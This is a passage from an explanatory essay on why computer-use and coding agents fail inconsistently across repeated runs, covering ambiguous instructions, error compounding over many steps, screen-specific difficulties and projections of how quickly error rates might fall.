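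*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks. The model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. It passed 19.3% of individual runs. If every task had carried that same chance, the model would have passed all five runs on about one task in 3,700, rather than 12 in 87.

Retrying helps little with tasks that an agent always fails, but it can help with tasks the agent sometimes passes, if the user can recognise a good result and undo a bad one. A single benchmark run isn't enough to sort tasks into those the agent always fails, sometimes passes and always passes.

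Part of the inconsistency comes from the instructions. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld and examined three possible sources of inconsistency: randomness during execution, ambiguous instructions, and variation in the agent's own approach. They found that reliability depends on how clearly the task is specified and how much the agent's behaviour changes between runs. They recommend letting agents ask about ambiguous tasks and favouring strategies that stay the same from run to run. An agent that chooses between two readings of a vague request would sometimes fail even if every click were accurate.

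### Coding has the same problem

Errors also compound in tasks that agents do without a graphical interface. Ord's half-life came from software and research tasks, where success also falls as tasks get longer. Ma and colleagues' checking system also helped on a set of command-line tasks, raising Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 69.7% to 77.2%. Repeated runs show a similar pattern too. In METR's data, according to figures that Zhao cites, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

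Screens do add difficulties. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, a pop-up advertisement keeps moving. A person can close it easily, but the agent clicks where the close button was in its screenshot, and by then the button has moved. Such tasks help explain why, of the workflows that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard.

Mistakes are also easier to catch and undo in code than in on-screen tasks. A failed test shows the agent that something is wrong, and version control can restore an earlier version of a file. An expense portal, however, may accept the wrong amount without warning. So even if agents made equally many mistakes in both settings, they could leave more of them uncorrected in on-screen tasks.

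Errors compound for coding agents too, and their time horizons still doubled every few months, so compounding gives no special reason to expect computer use to stall. In the formula, halving the rate of unrepaired errors doubles the length of task an agent can complete. Cutting Opus 4.8's rate from an estimated 0.6% per step to the 0.016% needed for 95% success over 318 steps would take a little over five halvings, or about 21 months at four months each. That assumes the remaining failures become rarer at the same pace as the earlier ones did. More accurate clicking won't help an agent that misses a message or fails to ask a question, so those failures could take longer to fix, or they could decline quickly once developers train for them.
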